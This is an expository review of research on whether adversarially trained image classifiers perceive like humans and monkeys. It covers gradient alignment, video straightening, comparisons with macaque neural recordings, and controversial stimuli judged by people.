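In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it another label, as an attacker does, but they measure the change with a robust network's features. A search that uses pixel distance favours faint changes scattered over the whole image, because it counts them as small, but a robust network's features count them as large. Zaher and colleagues report that their search, which also uses an image generator, produces changes that people can understand.

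NIGHTS mostly concerns visible properties such as pose and colour, so a model that agrees better with people on it will not necessarily agree better when judging which objects belong together. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses a large set of such judgements, in which people saw three images and picked the odd one out. People often disagree, so even a perfect model could match only about 67% of the answers, while guessing would match 33%.

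More robust networks are not more humanlike in general either. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks on 106 benchmarks of visual tasks and of similarity to human behaviour and primate brains. Average agreement with human behaviour explained only 7.1% of the variation in robustness at the smallest perturbation limit, a quarter of one brightness step. At limits of half a step and one step, it had no statistically significant relationship with robustness, and many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness. Some of the best predictors of robustness were tests of whether a network labels pictures by shape instead of texture.

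This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it first appears. Hoak and colleagues' networks differed in design and training as well as robustness, whereas Croce and colleagues compared each network with a robust version of itself. Hoak and colleagues also allowed only tiny changes to the images so that the networks' scores would spread out. Resistance to a change of one brightness step is much weaker than the robustness of the networks used to steer people's reports.

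### Straighter paths through a video

The frames of a video trace a path through the space of all images. If a white dot moves one pixel to the right in each frame against a black background, each step darkens one pixel and brightens the next. The directions of successive steps in pixel space are then 120 degrees apart. In a system that recorded only the dot's position, the path would be a straight line.

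Earlier experiments by Olivier Hénaff and colleagues had found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel space. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured whether networks straighten videos too. If $x_t$ is a network's activity for frame $t$, the curvature at that point is the angle between one step and the next:

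$$v_t = x_t - x_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}\right)$$

The average of these angles over the video is 120 degrees for the dot in pixel space, and zero for a straight path.

Standard image classifiers made the paths more curved than they were in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier made them straighter than its standard counterpart did, and most made them straighter than they were in the pixels. The effect occurred in both convolutional networks and transformers. A robust ResNet-50 also gave steadier predictions from frame to frame than a standard one on videos unlike its training images.

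The effect depends on the task. Harrington and colleagues tested 12 networks that assign a category to each pixel, and adversarial training barely straightened their paths, which stayed more curved than the input. A plausible reason is that the correct output for such a network changes whenever something moves, while the correct label for a video of a dog stays "dog".

Straightness is suggestive but indirect evidence about similarity. Simple filters modelled on the early visual system straighten videos without recognising anything, so a network could share this property with people and still group objects quite differently. Harrington and colleagues compared networks with a known property of human perception, but did not ask people to judge what the networks treated as alike.

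### Adversarial training or any kind of smoothing?

Adversarial training makes a network's scores change more slowly around each image. If that is all that matters, other ways of smoothing the scores should also produce human-looking gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tried randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output for an image with its average output over noisy copies:

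$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet pictures, without adversarial examples, and smoothed it with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They then altered pictures by following the smoothed network's gradient, averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step, until the pictures resembled the target category. Less noise scattered parts of the target across the picture, while more noise tended to produce one coherent object. So adversarial training isn't necessary for gradients to look meaningful, at least to the researchers who judged them.

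Feather and colleagues' metamer experiments seem to conflict with Kaur and colleagues' result, since training on random perturbations did not make metamers more recognisable. But these perturbations were only as large as the adversarial ones. Kaur and colleagues' noise, with $\sigma = 0.5$, has a length of about 194 in an ImageNet picture, which is more than the typical distance between two photographs, and they also averaged the network's output over it. A little random noise may therefore provide too little smoothing to have the same effect. A theoretical result in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also connects Gaussian noise in training with better-aligned gradients.

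Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that covers several training methods. Like Shamir and colleagues, they picture natural photographs as lying on a low-dimensional surface. A network's gradient has a part that runs along the surface, where one photograph changes into another, and a part that leaves it. One way to smooth a network is to penalise the gradient's squared length, and this penalty splits in the same way:

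$$\lambda \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\mathrm{on}} f \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \nabla_{\mathrm{off}} f \rVert^2$$

The network needs some sensitivity to changes along the surface to tell cats from dogs, so reducing that sensitivity makes it less accurate. Reducing its sensitivity to changes off the surface doesn't reduce its accuracy on natural photographs, so adversarial training removes that first. The network remains sensitive to changes that move one natural-looking image towards another, and people can recognise these changes.

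Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. All three first made the networks less sensitive to changes off the surface. They reduced sensitivity along it only at stronger settings, where accuracy fell steeply. To measure how natural the gradients looked, the researchers compared them with those of a diffusion model, which has learned what photographs look like. The resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined.

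The peak fits the experiments on people, in which a training budget of 3 worked better than 1 or 10. However, the measure of resemblance is itself a network, though it matches human judgements fairly well. Srinivas and colleagues also note that they have no rigorous proof that robust training of deep networks must work this way.

Smoothing probably explains much of the change in the gradients, but it may not explain everything that adversarial training does. Harrington and colleagues found that networks built to withstand blur, noise and small shifts did not straighten videos as adversarially trained ones did. A network with added noise and fixed filters modelled on the early visual system did not either, though other researchers had reported that it resists some attacks. None of these methods averages a network's output over noisy copies of an image, so it is still unclear whether randomised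 smoothing would straighten videos.

### Robustness from human-looking gradients

If robust networks have human-looking gradients, would training a network to have such gradients make it robust? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, added a term to the usual loss that compares the network's gradient for each category $t$ with a chosen direction $g(x,t)$:

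$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \sum_t \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Training uses no perturbed images. Nobody knows what the ideal human-looking gradient is, so the researchers tried several substitutes. The simplest substitute points from the training image towards one arbitrary picture of category $t$, and the most elaborate comes from a diffusion model. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

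| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | Attacked, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one picture per category | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

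Training for gradients alone produced nearly as much resistance to $\ell_2$ attacks as adversarial training. With a vision transformer, it scored much higher, 61.02% compared with 42.99% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. Giving the extra term more weight made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust, as Srinivas and colleagues' account predicts. They prove that, for very small random perturbations, a network's gradients lie along the surface of natural images exactly when the network is relatively insensitive to changes off that surface.

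The row for one picture per category complicates the claim that these networks are robust because they are human-like. The direction from a photograph of a ship to one particular photograph of a frog is a poor guide to what would make the ship look like a frog to a person, and blending in a real photograph did not change people's reports in Gaziv and colleagues' control. Yet training networks so that their gradients pointed in such directions raised their accuracy under attack from zero to 46.63%. Much of the protection seems to come from gradients that vary smoothly across the image, as photographs do, whether or not those gradients capture what people look for in a frog.

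## Adversarially trained networks compared with the visual cortex of monkeys

Researchers can compare networks directly with a brain, as well as with people's answers, by using electrodes to record how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to each picture. The recordings usually come from macaques. Many are from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and some are from V4, an earlier stage.

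The results seem to conflict. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) reports that robust networks largely agreed with one another about which pictures were easy to classify, but agreed with monkeys no better than standard networks did. In other experiments, robust networks were much better than standard ones at predicting how monkey neurons respond to changes in a picture.

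### Do two systems find the same pictures hard?

An observer who has to tell cars from chairs can be described as combining all the evidence in a picture into one number, the decision variable, and answering "car" if that number is above a threshold. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each picture's number falls. The number also indicates how clear or ambiguous the picture was.

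Suppose three observers give each of four pictures of cars a number, and a positive number means "car". Car 1 is seen from above and car 4 is in deep shade.

| Picture | Observer A | Observer B | Observer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Car 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Car 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Car 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

Each observer gets three of the four right, but A and C both have trouble with shade, while B has trouble with the unusual angle. The correlation between two observers' numbers, called the decision variable correlation, is 0.97 for A and C and −0.94 for A and B. Qian and colleagues calculate it for brains and networks as follows.

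1. Take two classes, such as cars and chairs, and collect each system's response to every picture. For a monkey these are the firing rates of its neurons, and for a network the activity of its second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce each system's responses to the 25 directions in which they vary most. Some networks have millions of units in that layer, too many for the next step to give stable results.
3. Find the axis that best separates the two classes in each system, and place every picture on it. The position is the picture's decision variable.
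4. Correlate the positions in the two systems separately for each class. If both classes went into one correlation, any two systems that can tell cars from chairs would seem alike.
5. Correct for noise, then average over every class in every pair of classes.

The correction is needed because random variation lowers the correlation even between identical systems. Qian and colleagues split each monkey's neurons, or each network's units, into two halves and find the decision variables for each half. They then compute

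$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}$$

where $r_{\text{cross}}$ is the typical correlation between half of one system and half of the other, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the typical correlation between two halves of the same system. If halves of the same system correlate at only 0.5, and halves of different systems at 0.3, the corrected figure is 0.6. This recovers the true value as long as the noise in the two halves is independent.

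Earlier studies compared systems by counting shared errors, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Qian and colleagues show that differences in accuracy limit kappa. If one observer is right 30 percentage points more often than the other, kappa can't exceed about 0.45, however similar their errors are. Decision variable correlation avoids this problem.

### Two monkeys and their networks

The recordings came from two macaques looking at 3,200 pictures, 400 from each of eight classes: animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. Each picture showed a computer-rendered object against a natural scene. Qian and colleagues used about 100 neurons per monkey, V4 and IT combined, and averaged their responses over 50 showings of each picture.

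| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| Nine robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger or more varied data with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Among the standard networks, all trained on ImageNet, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys less well (a correlation of −0.70). A second set of recordings, from 168 usable neurons in one monkey, showed the same trend. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026), in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, note that other recent work has also found such a reversal, after years in which better classifiers were better models of the brain.

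But accuracy doesn't explain the result for robust networks. They label about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly on average, compared with about 76% for the standard ones. If lower accuracy alone made networks more monkey-like, the robust networks should have resembled monkeys slightly more than the standard ones did.

Some of the agreement between networks and monkeys may be due to simple properties of the pictures. Qian and colleagues also compared the raw pixel values with the two monkeys and found correlations of 0.15 and 0.20. A linear classifier using only the pixels could separate pairs of classes with about 70% accuracy, because outlines are often enough to tell a car from a chair. The networks' correlation of 0.29 is therefore not very far above that of unprocessed pixels.

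The correlation of 0.57 between the monkeys is an uncertain benchmark because it comes from a single pair of animals. It also depends on where the electrodes are, because the monkeys correlated at 0.63 in V4 but only 0.41 in IT. The sample of 100 neurons is also tiny. The noise correction can allow for unreliable neurons, but it can't recover a pattern that none of the recorded neurons carried.

The monkeys only looked at the pictures and made no choices, so the "decision variable" is what a linear classifier could extract from their neurons. Other linear methods gave nearly the same correlation between the monkeys, but the brain may read out its own activity in some other way. The robust networks also weren't matched one by one with standard versions of themselves. So the drop from 0.29 to 0.27 is no reason to think that adversarial training makes networks less like monkeys, though it brought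 no visible improvement.

### How easily a monkey's neurons are disturbed

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked monkey neurons. An attack on a network uses the network's gradient, which nobody can compute for a brain, so they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to recordings from 21 sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex and attacked the fitted model. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, used its neurons' responses to improve the model, and repeated this over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

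For each IT site and each network unit, they measured the largest change in response that a perturbation of a given size could cause, divided by how much the response normally varies from picture to picture. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of robust networks. The sensitivity measured at the IT sites is a minimum, because a better model of the monkey's neurons would have allowed stronger attacks.

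Some of these perturbations were practically invisible to people. At an $\ell_2$ length of 1, which is less than the change from turning one black pixel white, people asked whether two pictures were identical were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, yet the neurons still responded to the change. At an average length of about 4, a perturbed picture from the category that normally drove a site least, such as dogs, could drive it as strongly as pictures from the category that normally drove it most. These experiments measured neurons in a monkey but detection in people, so they don't show whether the monkey could see the changes.

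Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that a visual system that seems robust has such sensitive parts. They suggested that primate vision might be less robust than it seems, or that some later process corrects the errors. *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog, 2022) argues that the paradox rests on the assumption that a few neurons carry the category. If the brain reads "dog" from the joint activity of very many neurons, an attacker can push one of them far out of its normal range without changing the answer. On this view, we can't infer anything about the robustness of a whole system from the robustness of its units. The comment assumes that the monkey still saw a dog, which Guo and colleagues didn't test.

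The comparison with networks calls for the same caution, because two systems can be equally sensitive overall but to different changes. Researchers have used networks to design pictures that should raise or lower the activity of particular neurons, to find out whether robust networks respond to the same changes as monkeys.

### Controlling neurons with pictures

Two of the researchers who used a robust network to change what people report seeing later used one to change neural activity in monkeys. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) fitted a robust ResNet-50 to about ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys. Overnight, they used the fitted model to design subtle changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of chosen sites without affecting the others. The next day,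 the activity moved in the intended direction by about 2.7 standard deviations of its normal range, about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. The model had predicted a larger and more selective effect.

The main experiments used no standard network for comparison, so they show that a robust network can control neurons but not that adversarial training is the reason. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard and a robust ResNet-50 to the same neurons, in parts of IT that respond to faces, using 800 natural photographs. The two models predicted responses to further photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 steps, from a version that should suppress a neuron to one that should excite it.

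| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The figures are correlations between intended and measured responses, averaged over the five most reliable sites in each monkey. Prince and colleagues also made controversial stimuli, pictures that one model predicted would excite a neuron and the other predicted would suppress it. The neurons responded as the robust model predicted. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a later stage of the project that extended the test to five macaques and ten networks. The adversarially trained networks again gave the most consistent control of neural responses.

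### Good predictions, poor control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* how two models can predict brain responses equally well but control them so differently. A fitted model multiplies each image feature by a weight. Natural photographs vary a lot in coarse features and very little in the finest detail, so they hardly constrain the weights on fine detail. A model can get those weights badly wrong and still predict well.

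Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature $a$, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs, while a fine feature $b$ has a standard deviation of 0.01. The true response is $a$, but noise in the recordings leads to the fitted model $a + 3b$, which still explains 99.9% of the variation across photographs. To excite the neuron, however, the program changes the picture in the direction of the model's weights, (1, 3), which is mostly a change in $b$. Under the model, a step of length 1 should raise the response by 3.16, but the actual increase is 0.32.

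This fits what the experimenters saw. The models that failed to control the neurons tended to add fine detail that had little effect on them, though some of these models could still predict which of another model's pictures would work. A robust network's features respond less to faint detail, so the regression presumably has fewer such weights to get wrong.

It also removes most of the apparent conflict with Qian and colleagues, who compared systems on pictures without adversarial changes. On such pictures, Prince and colleagues found no clear difference between robust and standard networks either. The robust network's advantage appeared on pictures changed in a direction in which photographs rarely vary.

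To predict a neuron's responses, researchers fit new weights to the network's features, so the network only needs to contain features that can be combined to match those responses. Decision variable correlation instead uses the axis that best separates the classes in each system, without fitting one system to the other. A network may therefore have most of the features that IT neurons respond to and still combine them differently when it tells cars from chairs.

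Qian and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with those of Guo and colleagues, who found that a robust ResNet-50 was the best starting model of IT on three measures, two of which used ordinary photographs. But Guo and colleagues searched the network's layers and chose one before the second-to-last, while Qian and colleagues tested only the second-to-last. Guo and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training moves the most IT-like layer deeper into the network. Repeating Qian and colleagues' analysis at every layer would show how much the choice of layer matters.

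### Training networks to match brains

Dapello and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, networks trained to match recordings from monkey IT became more robust and behaved more like people.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment with human brain recordings that had a similar outcome. Networks trained to match later areas of the visual pathway became more robust than those trained to match earlier ones. Pairing each picture with the brain's response to a different picture did not have this benefit, so the gain came from the content of the recordings. Shao and colleagues then tested whether the networks were more robust because they relied more on coarse or medium-sized detail. The shift towards medium-sized detail correlated almost perfectly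 with robustness (rank correlation 0.98), but training networks directly to rely on it did not make them more robust. Relying on coarse detail helped only modestly.

None of this contradicts the finding that robust networks match monkeys no better. Networks may become robust by becoming more brain-like, but adversarial training may make them robust without that change.

### Robust networks resemble one another

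The figure of 0.69 suggests that adversarial training makes networks of different designs more alike. Robust networks agreed with one another more than the two monkeys did, and they agreed much less with standard networks. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found something similar on CIFAR-10, where adversarially trained networks of different designs ignored many of the same changes.

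Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks for a given task are so alike that "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found this claim too strong. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar internal activity but agreed less on how to label ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of ImageNet, even the internal activity showed no consistent trend on ordinary photographs. The disagreement over labels came largely from the last layer, and retraining that layer made the networks agree more. Qian and colleagues in effect replace it with a new linear classifier, which may be why they found so much agreement.

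Agreement among robust networks might seem to be a sign that they have found the right way to sort pictures. If so, the monkeys haven't found it. A rough calculation shows how far apart the two are. If the peculiarities of individual networks and individual monkeys are independent, then what the robust networks have in common correlates with what the monkeys have in common at about

$$\frac{0.27}{\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.57}} \approx 0.43$$

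This is higher than 0.27, so the quirks of individual networks hide part of the resemblance. But it is far below 1, so averaging over additional robust networks would not make them match the monkey visual cortex.

A more ordinary explanation is that the networks were trained in similar ways. They learned from the same photographs, and their training penalised sensitivity to perturbations defined in much the same way. Six of the ten robust networks in Qian and colleagues' appendix (the main text counts nine) come from two research projects. In the Gaussian problem that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, adversarial training moves a network's measure of distance towards the attacker's. Networks that all move towards the same attacker's measure will resemble one another more, whether or not that measure resembles a monkey's. If this explanation is right, networks trained against a very different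 set of perturbations, such as small rotations or changes of lighting, should converge on a different solution.

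## Adversarially trained networks set against each other, with people as judges

If two networks each label 95% of a set of photographs correctly, they are both right on at least 90% of them, so ordinary photographs seldom show which network works more like a person. The more accurate network may even be the less human-like one. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. These traces help because owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

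Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte proposed generating images that two networks confidently put in different categories, then asking people what they see. They called these images controversial stimuli. People can't agree with both networks, so at least one must judge the image differently from people, and sometimes both do.

An adversarial example is a special case of a controversial stimulus, in which a network disagrees with the correct answer. Attackers usually assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, so they have to keep their perturbations small. A search for controversial stimuli can use any image, because people judge the results afterwards.

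### Robust networks against standard ones

To find an image that network $A$ recognises as category $a$ and network $B$ as category $b$, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score:

$$c(x) = \min\big\{p_A(a|x),\ 1-p_A(b|x),\ p_B(b|x),\ 1-p_B(a|x)\big\}$$

The score is high only if all four quantities are high, so each network must assign a high probability to its own category and a low probability to the other network's. Each category's probability comes from a separate output rather than a softmax, so a network can assign high probabilities to several categories in an image or to none.

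In the main experiment, Golan and colleagues compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. In each of two rounds, 30 people looked at 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs, and rated how likely each of the ten categories was to be present. The table gives the average correlation between a network's outputs and one person's ratings, as reported in the preprint. It leaves out a simple statistical model that did badly on both kinds of image.

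| Network | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, VGG-16 | 0.166 | 0.894 |
| Standard, Wide ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| Standard, predictive coding network | 0.208 | 0.812 |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| Adversarially trained, $\ell_2$ budget 1 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| Joint energy model | 0.351 | 0.827 |

The robust networks predicted people's ratings of controversial images about twice as well as most of the standard ones, but did worse on ordinary photographs, where they also make more mistakes. When a robust network and a standard one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust network. Images that two standard networks disagreed about didn't look like any of the categories.

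Some of people's ratings of the strangest images probably reflect faint resemblances that they would not have mentioned without prompting. In pilot tests, a few people gave every category a zero for any image that wasn't a photograph. The researchers therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for spotting the difficult ones.

Images on which two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable too. Assigning categories to such images clearly distinguishes the networks from people, but it is poor evidence about where they place the boundary between cats and horses. Classifiers learn to tell categories apart, and ordinary training does not teach them to reject images that contain no object.

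### Searching an image generator

Reznik, Golan and colleagues avoided this problem by searching only among pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator, BigGAN, learned from ImageNet to turn 128 random numbers and a choice of category into a picture.

1. Choose two robust networks and give each a different target category, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
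2. Draw 22 candidate inputs for the generator. Each consists of the 128 numbers and two more that set the mixture of the two categories.
3. Generate the 22 pictures and calculate a loss for each, $-\log p_1(\text{lion}|x) - \log p_2(\text{race car}|x)$.
4. Draw the next candidates from nearer the inputs with the lowest losses, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The loss is low only if both networks give their targets a high probability. If each gives 0.9, the loss is about 0.2, but if one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 4.6. The evolutionary search uses no gradients, so it also works on networks whose gradients would mislead an attacker.

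Two of the four networks were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four had learned to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, and they label between 42% and 62% of photographs correctly under a strong attack of that size. The researchers used eight target categories: a bird, a frog, a dog, a lion, a ship and three other vehicles. They needed 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of the six pairs of networks and the 56 ways to assign a pair two different categories. They found 991 of them with eight searches per combination, so strong disagreements between robust networks were not hard to find.

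Sixty people judged the pictures online with no time limit, with ten people judging each picture. For each one, they chose between the two target categories and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The pictures contained object-like forms, some easy to recognise and others ambiguous.

### Why the average had to be 50%

The table shows how often each network agreed with individual people's choices on the 504 pictures that targeted it. The last column gives a score that takes confidence into account.

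| Network | Agreement (95% interval) | Confidence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% (47.3 to 55.3) | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% (46.7 to 54.8) | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3% (45.3 to 53.3) | 0.074 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% (44.5 to 52.4) | 0.021 |

The two networks label each picture differently, so anyone who picks one of the two labels agrees with one network and disagrees with the other. The four rates therefore had to average about 50% whichever labels people picked, and that average doesn't show that robust networks predict what people see no better than a coin toss. Two networks that matched people on 95% of all images would also average 50% here, because the search would have collected images from the few on which the networks disagree.

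People sided with each of the four networks about equally often, with every rate within two points of 50%. If one network had been human-like, its rate would have been far above the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation. For each network, they generated artificial answers from its category preferences, adding enough variability to make the artificial people disagree with one another as much as the real ones did. The network used to generate the answers scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. If a real network had scored 86%, the other three would have averaged about 38%. In the direct contests, each network received between 42.1% and 57.9% of the answers, and no split differed significantly from even.

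People were not guessing, since the majority vote of a picture's other nine judges predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. So each network lost on roughly 250 pictures, most of which people could classify consistently. For the most divisive picture from each combination, the networks gave their own target, on average, 99% of the probability they split between the two categories.

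Reznik and colleagues also separately analyzed the pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the networks' agreement with people ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. For answers that people marked as certain, it ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, although the majority vote of other people predicted these answers about 93% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to these subsets, since every answer still counts for one network and against the other. But they also show that even when people were sure of what they saw, no network agreed with them much more than half the time.

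### Taking confidence into account

The confidence-weighted score can detect a resemblance that simple agreement misses. For each person, the researchers ranked the answers from least to most confident and gave each rank a plus or minus sign according to the category chosen. They did the same with the network's preferences, using the difference between its scores for the two categories as its confidence. With $r_i$ for the person's signed rank on picture $i$ and $s_i$ for the network's, the score over $n$ pictures is

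$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, s_i}{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated answers score about zero. Suppose a person sees three pictures and answers "certainly a bird", "probably a frog" and "a bird, at a guess", which gives ranks of +3, −2 and +1. A network with ranks of +2, −3 and −1 disagrees only about the last picture, on which both had little confidence, and scores 11/14, or 0.79. A network with ranks of −2, −3 and +1 also disagrees about just one picture, but it is the one the person was sure of, so the network scores 1/14, or 0.07.

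The two convolutional networks scored slightly but significantly above zero, and the two transformers did not, though no network differed significantly from any other. Unlike the agreement rates, these scores don't have to average to chance, because two networks can prefer their opposing labels with different strengths. The small positive average suggests that the networks were a little less confident when people disagreed with them. But the resemblance is weak compared with that between people, since the average answers of the other participants scored about 0.74 over the full set of pictures.

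### Seventeen networks that took no part in the search

When the researchers tested each of the four networks on pictures designed to make the other three disagree, its agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. Much of the disagreement with people that a targeted search finds is therefore specific to the network it targets, as the results with model metamers had suggested.

They then tested 17 more robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, excluding close relatives of the original four. Since the search had not used these networks, their agreement rates did not have to average 50%. The rates ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, above chance but below the 85.9% that other people's majority vote achieved.

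A majority vote is a demanding standard because it averages away individual differences, so Reznik and colleagues also compared the networks with single people. Two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time on average, while a robust network and a person did so 67.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Ordinary variation between individuals therefore doesn't fully explain why robust networks disagree with people.

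Two of the 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, no more often than a network agreed with a person. The same ordinary pictures may be easy for different robust networks, as Qian and colleagues reported, but the networks may still place category boundaries differently for unusual ones.

Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often the 17 networks agreed with people and their accuracy under attack, their accuracy on unaltered photographs, or their number of weights. The correlations lay between −0.31 and 0.15. If greater robustness made categories more human-like, the most robust networks should have agreed with people most. With only 17 networks, a correlation would need to reach about 0.48 to be significant, even without a correction for multiple tests, so the results can't rule out a moderate relationship. But there is no sign of one in the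 original four networks either. On pictures that targeted other networks, ResNet-101, the least robust, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust.

All 21 networks were robust, so the experiment can't show whether adversarial training had brought their categories closer to ours. Golan and colleagues' earlier comparison suggests that it had, at least on CIFAR-10. The two results are consistent if making a non-robust network somewhat robust brings its categories closer to ours, while further gains on the same benchmark have little effect.

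### How much the selection matters

Reznik and colleagues went looking for disagreements, so finding them is little evidence of how common they are. Networks and people might agree on nearly all the pictures that BigGAN can produce. The simulation shows that a human-like network would have won its contests, so selection doesn't force every network to do badly. But it doesn't measure what share of the possible pictures networks and people disagree about.

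The choice of pictures may also have put the 17 additional networks at a disadvantage. They were trained on much the same photographs and against the same kind of perturbation as the four that guided the search, so pictures that are difficult for those four may be unusually difficult for them too. Researchers did not choose the pictures to be difficult for people. If they had chosen pictures that people disagree about, two people would have agreed less than 81.3% of the time, and the gap might have been smaller.

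A fair comparison would require searching for pictures that target one person's vision, as the researchers did with each network. Nobody can run such a search, so human brains might have peculiar weaknesses that remain undiscovered. Guo and colleagues came closest to a direct attack when they disturbed individual neurons in a monkey, but they did not test what it saw.

An indirect search is possible, however. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* describes an experiment in which 246 people read almost 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits. The researchers first trained a network to predict the group's answers, then trained a separate version for each person. The personal version predicted that person's answers better than the group network did for 241 people, by about five percentage points on average. The researchers then used pairs of personal networks to generate digits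 that the two people should read differently. These digits divided the pairs as intended more often than a random baseline.

So people have individual category boundaries that researchers can target to some extent. But a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5 is ambiguous to almost everyone, and getting two people to disagree about it is much easier than making one of them certain that a lion is a race car. A network fitted to a few hundred answers also only roughly approximates a person, so the experiment can't rule out that people have stranger weaknesses. For now, the comparison between people and the 17 untargeted networks is the fairest available, because the search didn't target people either.

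### Outside the training budget

The pictures also lie far outside the range that adversarial training covers. At a budget of 4/255, an attacker can move an ImageNet photograph a distance of at most about 6, less than a twentieth of the typical distance between two photographs. Adversarial training doesn't directly constrain how a network responds to images in the space between. Reznik and colleagues accept that their results are not a failure of robustness in this technical sense.

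That is a good defence of the networks as products that meet a specification, but not of the idea that they have learned to see as people do. People had never seen these pictures either, yet they agreed on most of them. Images made with robust networks changed people's reports in some experiments, which shows that training on small perturbations has some effect far outside the perturbation budget. Reznik and colleagues' experiment shows that this effect is too weak to make the networks' category boundaries match people's.

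Staying within the budget doesn't guarantee human-like labels either, because a budget can permit too much as well as too little. Golan and colleagues mention experiments in which a person alters an image by hand, within a permitted distance, until it belongs to another category. A network that keeps its original label for the altered image is robust by definition, even though people would judge that label wrong.

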